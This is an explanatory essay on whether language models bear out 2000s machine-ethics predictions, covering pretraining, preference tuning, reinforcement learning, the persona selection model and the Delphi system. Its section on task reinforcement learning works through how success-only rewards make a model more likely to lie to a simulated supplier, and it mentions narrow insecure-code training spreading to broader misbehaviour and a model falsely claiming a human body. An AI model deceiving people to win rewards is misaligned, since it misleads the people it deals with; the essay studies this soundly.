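# Do language models vindicate the 2000s prediction that machines would have to learn morality?

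## What machine ethicists predicted about learned morality

Machine ethics, also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics, is a field of computer science and philosophy concerned with giving computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit distinguished it from computer ethics, which is about what people do with computers rather than what the machines themselves do. Colin Allen was a philosopher of science and mind at Indiana University, Wendell Wallach a lecturer at Yale's bioethics centre, and Iva Smit a consultant who designed decision-making simulations. With a few co-authors, they wrote much of the field's early theory.

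In the 2000s these machine ethicists argued that engineers could not make a machine moral just by programming an ethical theory into it, and that it would probably have to learn some of its morality. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice, explain their reasons and turn down many harmful requests, although their code contains no ethical theory. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of human writing. Post-training is all later training, including imitation of chosen answers, tuning that makes preferred answers more likely, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks.

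Machine ethicists in the 2000s committed themselves to rather little on several points. Whether their prediction has come true, as it seems to have at first, depends on what they actually claimed.

### The artificial moral agent

In an interview in *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen said that he was no ethicist and that he began with the technical question of whether anyone could compute the ethical theories of Kant, who grounded morality in universal duties, or Bentham, who judged acts by the happiness they produce. He took the question to an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner. In 2000 they and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which gave the field its central term.

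An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) set the goal of designing agents that "act as if they are moral agents". A year later they postponed the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, and admitted that they disagreed about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. Their standard was behavioural, so a language model can be evidence for or against their prediction whether or not it has an inner life. To meet that standard, a system has to recognise possible harm and choose its actions accordingly, so being harmless by accident is not enough.

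When a system is simple and works in a narrow setting, ordinary careful engineering may be enough, because designers may be able to foresee every option the system will face and program a response to each. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, expected that as machines acted more independently and in more settings, they would face more choices than designers could list in advance. They would then need what he called functional morality, the capacity to assess a moral challenge and respond to it.

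Allen had met a trivial case of the problem himself. After driving from Texas to California, he tried to buy fuel with a credit card, but the issuer's computer had flagged his account because he was almost 2,000 miles from home with no record of purchases along the way. A phone call fixed it. He and his co-authors asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused someone a life-saving operation in the same way. In *Moral machines*, the book that brought together the earlier papers, Wallach and Allen (2009) called the software of the day "ethically blind" because it made decisions that affected people without any explicit moral reasoning.

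### Three ways to build one

In a top-down approach, the engineer uses an ethical theory or a set of rules to control the machine's decisions. Wallach's examples are utilitarianism, the golden rule and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Asimov's laws, which he wrote for his fiction in the 1940s, forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and allow it to protect itself only when that doesn't conflict with the first two laws.

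In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its morality by learning, development or evolution, and no theory controls its decisions. As Wallach described it, the engineer creates an environment in which an agent explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour.

A hybrid approach combines learned moral responses with stated principles. The *Moral Machines* chapter *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009) presents the virtues as a natural hybrid, because a designer can describe a virtue in words and, on Aristotle's view, a person acquires it through experience.

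In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) trace the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches back to the computer scientist James Gips in 1991 and to the 2000 paper.

The term "bottom-up" covered a wide range of methods. Wallach allowed that the learner might be the engineer, who builds a system, watches it fail and adjusts it. In a second article of the same year, Wallach (2007) listed "fine tuning" as a bottom-up method, meaning an engineer's adjustments to a system until it reaches a specified goal. Almost anything developers do to a language model in post-training would fit this description. The description of an agent that explores a world and collects rewards is much narrower, and it does not fit pretraining, in which a model learns from text about people's conduct and does not act itself. Much of the later disagreement about whether the prediction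 succeeded depends on which description is used to judge it.

### Why coded theories would fall short

The first objection to a purely top-down machine was that its rules could conflict. In many of Asimov's stories, his three laws conflict or people give a robot competing orders. To apply the laws sensibly, a robot would need to know exceptions to them and a good deal about human motives. In 1985 Asimov added a law about harm to humanity as a whole and ranked it above the other three, but Wallach thought this did nothing to remove the dilemmas. Allen and colleagues made the same objection to professional philosophers' principles, which they said often recommend incompatible actions or none at all.

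A machine that follows a theory about consequences faces a second difficulty. To compare two actions, it has to add up the effects of each on everyone's welfare, but those effects have no natural end. Allen and colleagues concluded that some key ethical principles appear to lie beyond effective computation. An engineer can stop the sum after an hour or a year of foreseen effects, but the cut-off then partly determines which action is judged right, and the theory does not supply it. Allen and colleagues also argued that if nobody can run an ethical theory as a program, it is hard to see how the theory could be a sufficient guide for human beings.

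Wallach's list of problems for top-down designers includes framing the situation, giving the system adequate information, and factoring in what people want and why. He thought computers might well surpass people in the number of options they could consider, but that people were far better at framing a problem, recognising patterns, working with incomplete information and grasping the meaning of a choice. A coded theory cannot be applied until something else has described the situation in morally relevant terms, and no program of 2007 could do that outside a narrow domain.

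Philosophers have looked for an adequate moral theory for about three thousand years without agreeing on one. Wallach inferred that a machine built on any single theory would behave in ways some people found unacceptable.

He made exceptions for narrow domains. Four duties (respect, autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence) might serve for medical ethics, and utilitarianism for finance, where comparing costs and benefits is already customary. Judgments of the general case became harsher over the years, and by 2009 Wallach and Allen called top-down theorising "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". Peter Danielson, a philosopher who had built simulated moral agents, criticised that line in his review of their book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

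Danielson thought the authors had dismissed top-down engineering too quickly. He pointed to a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for trolley problems, thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They started from judgments shared by people in very different populations, and found them consistent with the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine permits harm as a foreseen side effect but forbids the same harm as a means. They wrote it as a logic program that could give understandable reasons for its choices. Danielson's other example was Ronald Arkin's work on military robots, which avoids disputes between ethical theories by relying on the agreed international rules of war.

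Both examples are good but narrow. The facts of a trolley problem are settled in advance, and the rules of war cover one kind of activity. The examples show that Wallach and Allen should have limited their verdict to machines that face open-ended situations. Language models face such situations, so this limit matters little here.

### How far the authors trusted learning

The machine ethicists listed several ways that machines might learn morality, but they did not say that learning would work just because coded theories had failed. Evolution would mutate and select artificial agents over many generations, in the hope that cooperation and fairness would emerge as they may have in nature. Staged development would take a machine through the steps of moral growth that the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg described in children. Learning from cases would train a system on situations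 that people have already judged. Learning from feedback would reward a system for good conduct as it acts.

Wallach wrote that in a bottom-up system, the goal works more as "an ideal to be discovered" than as a definition of what is moral. But an engineer still has to pick a score by which to select or reward the agents, and Wallach said it was unclear what the right goal for an evolving moral agent would be, or how anyone could usefully define it. In his other 2007 article, he asked how one would describe the survival of the "most moral". He also worried that greed might be essential to evolution, in which case the method would breed greed in machines that could otherwise do without it.

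Wallach also called evolution and learning "very slow processes", although artificial agents can pass through many generations in a few seconds. He wrote that it was open to question whether anyone could build complex moral faculties from the bottom up, and that success would depend largely on future breakthroughs. *Moral Machines* added that an agent whose moral capacities evolved in a virtual environment would not necessarily cope in the physical world.

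Allen and colleagues suggested that having machines develop morality through training, much as people do, might be the most practicable approach. They immediately added that this process is unreliable at producing moral people, and asked why it should work any better on machines.

Researchers also had very little experience with teaching machines morality. Machine learning had received much attention by 2007, but Wallach noted that researchers had hardly applied it to moral development. Artificial life, the simulation of evolving creatures in software, seemed to him to have stagnated. MIT had retired Cog and Kismet, two robots meant to learn through a body and social contact. The closest thing to a direct test was a small neural network built by Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor. He had trained it on descriptions such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved" to classify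 actions as acceptable or unacceptable. Wallach called the results mixed and took them as a sign that a network would probably also need top-down principles, both to be accurate and to explain its decisions.

In one of his more hopeful remarks, he suggested that if engineers could give one system a moral education, they might copy its software instead of teaching each machine separately. Developers of language models do this when they train a model once and run as many copies as they like.

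None of these texts predicts when machines would learn morality. "We're not futurists", Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote, adding that they did not know whether the apparent barriers to artificial intelligence were real or illusory. Wallach did cite Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would reach roughly human intelligence between 2020 and 2045, but he treated it as a subject for intense debate. He also said that if the limits of artificial moral agents became clear, people should rely less on autonomous systems and make more of the decisions themselves.

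### What the field built

The early field was small and varied. In 2005, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. Topics included Asimov's laws, a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, and whether moral judgment follows general principles at all. A few years later, *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, in Philosophy Now, described the work to date as philosophical reflection "peppered with a few experiments".

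The fullest count of those experiments comes from the University of Zürich. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight library databases, followed up related work by hand, and ended with 49 papers describing 48 machines. A paper qualified if it met these conditions:

- It implemented a system, or described a system or a language for ethical cases in enough detail for someone to implement it.
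- The system was explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, whether it got that sensitivity from rules or from data.
- Ethical behaviour was the main focus.
- It had appeared as a conference or workshop paper, journal article, book chapter or technical report.

The Zürich group left out purely theoretical work, whole books, and theses. They also left out simulations in which researchers watch ethics emerge among artificial agents, for instance through an evolutionary algorithm, but don't validate the result.

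An entry-by-entry count of Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification gives 30 top-down systems, 13 hybrids and 7 bottom-up systems, though their text puts the hybrids at a little less than a quarter. The earliest of the seven bottom-up papers dates from 2014, five years after *Moral Machines*. Only about a tenth of the authors used only learning techniques, and logical reasoning was the most common technology. More than half of the authors offered no evaluation of their system or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios. Tolmeijer and colleagues were surprised that so few researchers had built hybrids after the earlier calls for them.

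Seven is a low estimate of all the bottom-up work. The group excluded unvalidated simulations, which removed a whole line of evolutionary research, and included only one paper per author where several described similar systems. The count is probably fair for moral machines that someone else could build from the description. Machine ethicists therefore spent the decade after their founding texts building mostly the kind of system those texts had argued against. They never seriously tested bottom-up learning, and companies that wanted useful chatbots were the ones to test it on a large scale.

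The idea of bottom-up learning had also changed by 2020. In 2007, Wallach described an agent that explored an environment. Tolmeijer and colleagues later described a machine that can learn how to act if it receives enough correctly labelled data, and they included reinforcement learning and evolution among the possible techniques. A language model that developers tune on people's judgments of its answers fits the 2020 description far more easily than the 2007 one.

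### Four predictions

Machine ethicists in the 2000s argued largely by elimination that machines would have to learn morality. They held that a theory alone would not be enough, that something else had to supply the rest, and that learning was the main candidate. Their claim contains four predictions that evidence about language models can support or weaken, and they were much more confident in some than in others.

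1. Stated rules alone will not suffice. Allen, Wallach and Smit all argued for this, and Wallach and Allen stated it most firmly in 2009. They meant machines that work across many domains, and Wallach accepted that a single theory might serve within one. Danielson dissented, on the strength of special-purpose systems. A general-purpose machine that behaved acceptably on a coded theory and nothing else would refute the prediction.

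2. Machines will learn moral skill by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. Wallach gave this as his description of how bottom-up methods work, and it was barely a forecast. He called the outcome open to question, and Allen and colleagues went no further than saying that a developmental route might be the most practicable. A machine that picked up its moral skill mainly by reading would count against the prediction, even though it would still have learned.

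3. Learning will need stated principles beside it. Wallach thought it unlikely that any one strategy would suffice, and cited Guarini's network in support. Looking back in 2011, Wallach and colleagues summed up the earlier position in the words that hybrids "may be necessary" for sophisticated moral machines. That is moderate confidence, resting on one small experiment and a general argument about how many skills moral decisions call for.

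4. Emotion, a body and social life may be required. In 2006 Allen and colleagues left this open and said that only the attempt to build such agents would settle it. Wallach expected the answer to depend on the job: a financial system could calculate net welfare without emotional intelligence, while a care robot would have to read the feelings of the people around it. By 2011 he, Allen and Stan Franklin had become firmer about machines that deal with people socially, which they said will need an array of such capacities, among them empathy and an embodied relationship with the environment. For machines in narrow domains they thought that perhaps none would be needed.

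## How language models acquire moral behavior

Language models probably get most of their moral knowledge from pretraining. Post-training then teaches them to answer in a particular way by default. Reinforcement learning on tasks, which is part of post-training, resembles the learning by trial and reward that Wallach described in 2007. But its rewards usually measure whether the model completed a task, not how it treated people while doing so.

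### Pretraining

Before pretraining, a model is a network of random numbers, called parameters. The developer gathers a very large collection of books, web pages, articles and code, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1); θ)

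Here x_t is the token at position t, θ stands for the parameters, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a man in a story promises to keep his sister's secret and then tells everyone, and the next sentence begins "She felt". If the next word is "betrayed", the loss at that position is 0.51 when the model gave that word a probability of 0.6, and 3.0 when it gave it a probability of 0.05.

The formula contains no moral terms, but people choose their words partly on moral grounds, so a model that detects the moral features of a situation will predict those words better. A court describes a driver who killed someone on purpose differently from one whose brakes failed. An advice columnist's reply depends on which friend broke a promise. In an argument about assisted dying, the next objection often depends on whether the patient consented.

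Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model also has to represent what characters believe and want in order to continue a story plausibly. They give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the model after pretraining and before any further training. It continued a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job that he has secretly wanted for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances.

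When a story in the training data ends with a character behaving badly, the loss gives the model no reason to predict a different ending. Training rewards a model as much for predicting a self-serving excuse as for predicting a careful argument. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that models clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from predicting text, but he finds it puzzling that they learn good moral reasoning when the data contain so much that is bad.

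Language models may learn to distinguish good reasoning from bad partly because their training data contains bad reasoning. People often respond to an excuse by pointing out what is wrong with it, and a model that can detect the flaw will predict the response better. This would not explain why a model comes to prefer good reasoning in its own answers. After pretraining alone, it has no such preference and will continue a racist pamphlet in the same spirit.

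### Imitation of chosen answers

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, names him, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

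Post-training usually begins with examples of the desired answers. The model trains on requests paired with chosen answers, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining but counting only the answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 requests at this step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, after screening them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. The moral information in these examples is mostly indirect. They show how a considerate person answers a worried user, or how someone declines a request, usually without stating the principle behind the answer.

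These examples can change a model's expressed values quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and, at intervals during training, asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its classifications matched the researchers' for 92 of 100 sampled answers. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability neared its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, barely raised the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points.

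WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be neutral, and Bhatia and colleagues think the new models probably copied its neutrality. If so, a model can pick up a way of responding to moral questions from an older model's transcripts without anyone deciding that it should. They measured opinions on public issues, which are only part of morality, and did not study what pretraining contributed.

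### Preference tuning

In preference tuning, people or another model compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose a user skipped work to go to a concert and asks for a message telling his manager that he was ill. In answer A, the model declines to invent an illness and offers a short, truthful message that keeps his reasons private. In answer B, it writes a convincing but false account of food poisoning.

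A separate network, the reward model, gives each answer a number, r. To turn two rewards into a predicted preference, papers such as *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A's reward is 2 and B's is 1, a gap of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. With equal rewards the prediction is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. The reward model learns what rewards to assign from labelers' actual comparisons. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's choice. At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B, so a choice of B changes the rewards more.

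This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both changes none of the predictions. The reward model therefore ranks answers without setting a standard that an answer must meet. If both answers helped with the lie, one would still rank higher. The single number also combines honesty with everything else that labelers like, including tone, accuracy and length.

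The labelers' instructions affect which answer they choose. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user when training InstructGPT, but asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeler who followed the training priority might well have chosen the food poisoning answer. If that reversed the gap to −1, the predicted preference for the honest answer would fall to 27%. Even with shared instructions, two labelers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. Some developers now have a model compare answers using written principles, such as a constitution.

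The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from where it started. Its objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a request, y is the answer, π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model. E means the average over requests and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets the price of drifting. Without this penalty, the model could exploit errors in the reward model and collect high rewards for answers that nobody would like.

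The penalty also preserves the base model's influence. The formulas in Bhatia and colleagues' paper imply that, at the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the odds of A against B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the reward gap is 1 and β is 1, training multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A starting model that wrote the honest answer as often as the lie would now write it 73% of the time. If it wrote the honest answer once for every 99 lies, the honest share would rise only to 2.7%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the model would almost always write the honest answer in either case. Preference tuning changes how often a model gives answers it could already give, and the stronger the penalty, the more the result depends on the starting model.

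Preference data often contain little moral information. When Bhatia and colleagues continued training with UltraFeedback, a popular set of comparisons, they described the resulting changes in expressed values as small, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer about climate change by 27 points. They attributed the small changes to the fact that the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. When they built comparisons whose two answers expressed different values, preference tuning did change the values the model expressed. A model can learn something about lying from a comparison between an honest message and a false excuse about food poisoning, but not from one between two honest messages of different lengths.

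Post-training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The study mixed the groups' answers in eleven proportions and trained three base models on them using five procedures. All five amplified the imbalance on questions covered in training, so a group that supplied 70% of the answers would get more than 70% of the model's agreement. The effect was weakest for the two procedures that ended in reinforcement learning, and it shrank when models reasoned before answering.

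Liu and colleagues also tried to undo a one-sided preference. More imitation training on a roughly balanced mixture removed it, but preference tuning on a balanced mixture left it largely in place. This fits the finding that imitation sets many of a model's expressed values and later preference tuning often preserves them. The study used multiple-choice survey questions and models that are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over exactly to moral advice from a commercial chatbot. Still, they are evidence against treating a tuned model's opinions as an average of the opinions of the people who trained it.

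### Reinforcement learning on tasks

In reinforcement learning on tasks, a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the results, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a piece of software. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely, so the model learns from the results of its own actions. When the task involves tools, the model acts as an agent, searching files, running commands and choosing each step based on what happened before.

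Developers have expanded this training quickly, and its share of computing has been growing at the leading ones. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used only about 5% of its computing on post-training for R1, the model that made the method famous in early 2025. Post-training took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining.

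The reward usually measures success at the task, which can teach a model the wrong moral lesson. Suppose a model practises persuading a simulated supplier to promise delivery by Friday. It makes four attempts, and the reward is 1 if the supplier promises and 0 otherwise. Two attempts are honest, and one of them succeeds. The other two rely on a lie about a competing offer, and both succeed. Training methods that compare attempts subtract the average reward, here 0.75, from the reward for each attempt. The honest attempts score 0.25 and −0.75, and the dishonest ones score 0.25 each. Training therefore makes lying more likely, although the developer never asked for it. If all four attempts had succeeded, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing about honesty.

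A developer can penalize lying or have another model grade each attempt for honesty. But the agent would then get its moral standard from the developer's grading rather than work it out by dealing with suppliers.

### What the base model already contains

Early evidence that models learn moral distinctions from text came from BERT, a Google model trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues studied its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent sentences. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which the questions' embeddings varied most. They called this the moral direction and scored other phrases by their position along it.

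The scores agreed well with people's opinions. The correlation with yes-or-no answers was 0.78 for 29 participants in a controlled study and 0.79 for 234 people online, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The method also handled context, scoring "killing people" at −1.0 and "killing time" at 0.4. On a separate collection of paired statements that it had not been trained on, it picked the more acceptable statement 84% of the time. It also made odd mistakes, such as scoring "eating meat" at −0.6, about as bad as stealing, while the online participants put it at 0.8.

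This result depended partly on the researchers' choice of verbs. They chose verbs that earlier work had rated as clearly good, clearly bad or neutral. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best and sometimes absent. The moral direction shows that BERT's representations contained information about moral opinion that someone who knew what to look for could extract. Schramowski and colleagues denied that their work showed BERT to understand morality. They used a version of BERT adapted for comparing sentences, so the result may not be due to pretraining alone, but preference tuning played no part.

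If base models already contain this much, post-training may mainly bring it out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this the elicitation view. A stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches them a style and format. The book rejects the stronger version because base models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning learn to reason at length, and then do better on other reasoning tests. On this account, the elicitation view describes light post-training best and becomes less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning.

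### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply the elicitation view to character. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional machines. Post-training brings out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, the moral behavior that users see is largely the Assistant's. They say they are naming an existing idea and collecting the evidence for it.

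Some of that evidence comes from how training generalises. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. It had learned a fact about a character and used it when playing that character. The persona selection model would also explain why training on narrow misconduct, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly elsewhere, since a person who misbehaves in one way is more likely to misbehave in others.

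Assistants also talk like human characters even when the claims make no sense for an AI. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no reason to train models to make such claims, so human characters in the pretraining text are a likely source.

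The most direct evidence comes from models' internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Marks and colleagues, found persona vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Adding one of these vectors to the activity makes the model show the trait. This causal evidence is stronger than the mainly correlational evidence that Schramowski and colleagues gave for a moral direction in BERT. Training data, instructions and examples in a conversation can all strengthen or weaken activity along a persona vector, so training seems to change traits through the same directions as ordinary prompts do. Lu and colleagues (2025) found another direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

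Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), who added more descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining text. After post-training, the models behaved correspondingly better or worse. This result supports the claim that a model's conduct depends partly on the characters described in its pretraining text.

Some of the behaviour that people most associate with a chatbot's morality may be partly new in post-training. A small share of the features inside a post-trained model, under 1% in one study, has no counterpart in the base model, and these features often concern refusals and responses to false information. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide the model's next task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model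 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model, over many versions of the test, usually gave each side a probability of about half. Post-training had created a preference that affected the model's output even when it was writing the user's words.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to find disproportionately many of them and overrate the theory. They also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour, or whether the network could have aims of its own, separate from the character's. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the theory less accurate. They had not noticed this during 2025, but they offer no measurement to support that impression.

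The theory is also hard to refute. When a model makes a mistake unlike a human's, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play the character but lacked the ability. That may be true, but the same explanation can be used to dismiss a lot of contrary evidence. The evidence supports the theory much better as an account of where an assistant's traits come from than as a complete account of what the assistant will do.

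### How the training compares with the 2000s proposals

Each stage of training has a rough counterpart among the methods that machine ethicists proposed in the 2000s.

| Stage | Closest proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Learning from cases | Most of the text carries no agreed verdict, and the model takes no action |
| Imitation of chosen answers | Learning from cases that people have judged | Most examples show how to do ordinary tasks |
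| Preference tuning | Learning from feedback | The model gets a reward for an answer and never sees what follows from it |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | An agent that explores and earns rewards | The reward is usually for success, whatever the moral quality of the actions |

Post-training also counts as fine-tuning, the loosest item on Wallach's list, but it fits much less well with his idea that a bottom-up system would discover its moral goal. Developers choose the target at every stage, whether it is the next token, the answer a labeler prefers or a passed test. Preference tuning comes closest to discovery, because the reward model is trained to infer what people value from their choices. But those choices are human verdicts, so the language model does not learn that lying is wrong by lying to someone and seeing the harm.

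Even the reinforcement learning in preference tuning gives a model very little experience. In InstructGPT's training environment, the model received a request, wrote one answer, and got a reward. The episode ended there, so the training didn't include what happened afterward, such as whether the user who wanted to deceive his manager lost his job.

Most of a language model's moral learning therefore comes from records of human experience. People wrote about breaking promises, forgiving friends and regretting lies, whether they had done these things or only imagined them, and the model learned to predict what they wrote. As reinforcement learning on tasks grows, models will learn more from the results of their own actions. That will bring them closer to the agents Wallach described only if their rewards also depend on how they treat people.

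## The case that learning from human examples succeeded

No developer wrote an ethical theory into today's language models, yet they can discuss the morality of almost any situation a person describes. If "learning" covers any way of acquiring moral judgment from data, the machine ethicists of the 2000s seem to have been right.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) make one of the boldest claims of success. They write that, until recently, most people thought a machine with moral understanding would need a moral theory written in a programming language, values learned from people's choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning. They think that pretraining on internet text, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback have instead solved the problem of moral reasoning, at least for "a certain kind and degree" of it.

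Zhu and Lazar present this as a surprise, although they list learning among the things people expected. Preference tuning infers what people value from their choices, so the method that worked includes one of the approaches they say it replaced.

### Lazar's change of mind

Seth Lazar came to this view after holding the opposite one. In 2019 he and three colleagues won a small grant to study AI and moral skill, but the systems of the time performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed out of reach. Lazar mostly thought technical work on machine ethics was a waste of time. His examples of "obviously ludicrous" proposals include translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language and using machine learning to imitate human behaviour. He identifies the second with the bottom-up approach, citing Allen and Wallach.

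His first conversations with ChatGPT were all about moral cases, and they changed his mind about what machines could do. He now thinks the best models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and he attributes some of their understanding to predicting text.

Lazar's view is useful evidence because he had no stake in bottom-up machine ethics. He thinks the machines succeeded, but he gives the research programme no credit for it and has not withdrawn his verdict on the old proposals. He is confident only in what he calls the machines' analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand moral reasons, which he separates from the disposition to act on them.

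None of the machine ethicists of the 2000s appears to have claimed vindication. Other people make the case for them, and of these, the researchers who built Delphi use the most similar vocabulary.

### Delphi

Delphi is a language model trained to predict how people in the United States would judge everyday actions. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and elsewhere released it in 2021. A user types a short description of an action and Delphi returns a verdict. It labels "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

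Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for their method, which they call bottom-up. Rules conflict in real situations, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and machines have trouble deciding which rule should take priority. Learning from many people's judgments also leaves less room for the researchers' own moral opinions, because they don't have to pick the principles. They took the plan from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 collecting many people's judgments about many cases and looking for the patterns behind them.

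Their collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgments, compared with the 59 cases Guarini's network had learned from. The judgments came mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Most of the Norm Bank comes from an earlier dataset called Social Chemistry, and the team used software to rephrase entries and create new ones from them. For example, the software turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". The Norm Bank therefore contains fewer independent human judgments than its size suggests.

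The team started with Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that three of them had helped to train on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank for about three days.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 examples it had not seen and asked three crowdworkers whether each verdict was plausible. At least two of the three said yes for 92.8% of Delphi's verdicts, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, 79.4% for GPT-3.5 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that general training gives a model some moral sense but that developers also need to teach it morality explicitly.

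Their own figures weaken that conclusion. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included examples of the task, while GPT-4 got its score without any. Much of the gap may therefore reflect how much exposure each model had to the Norm Bank's style of verdict. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the data, about 1,700 judgments. Much of its moral knowledge probably came from its earlier training on text, since it could hardly have learned most of it from so few examples.

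Delphi also handled combinations of acts and circumstances that a list of forbidden acts could not. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The team wrote 259 situations of this kind, in which added context changes how an act should be judged. Delphi's verdict always shifted in the same direction as people's, and by the same amount in 74.5% of cases. This is good evidence that Delphi had learned more than which words sound bad.

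Its failures were of several kinds:

- On 8,094 statements that a group of people has some human right, such as "poor people have the right to own property", Delphi disagreed with 1.3%. The rate was 6.07% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall rate fell to 0.2%.
- It called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.
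- It made mistakes that people rarely make about extreme cases, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

The team took the statements about rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They needed a written list of principles to show where the crowd's judgments had caused errors in Delphi's answers.

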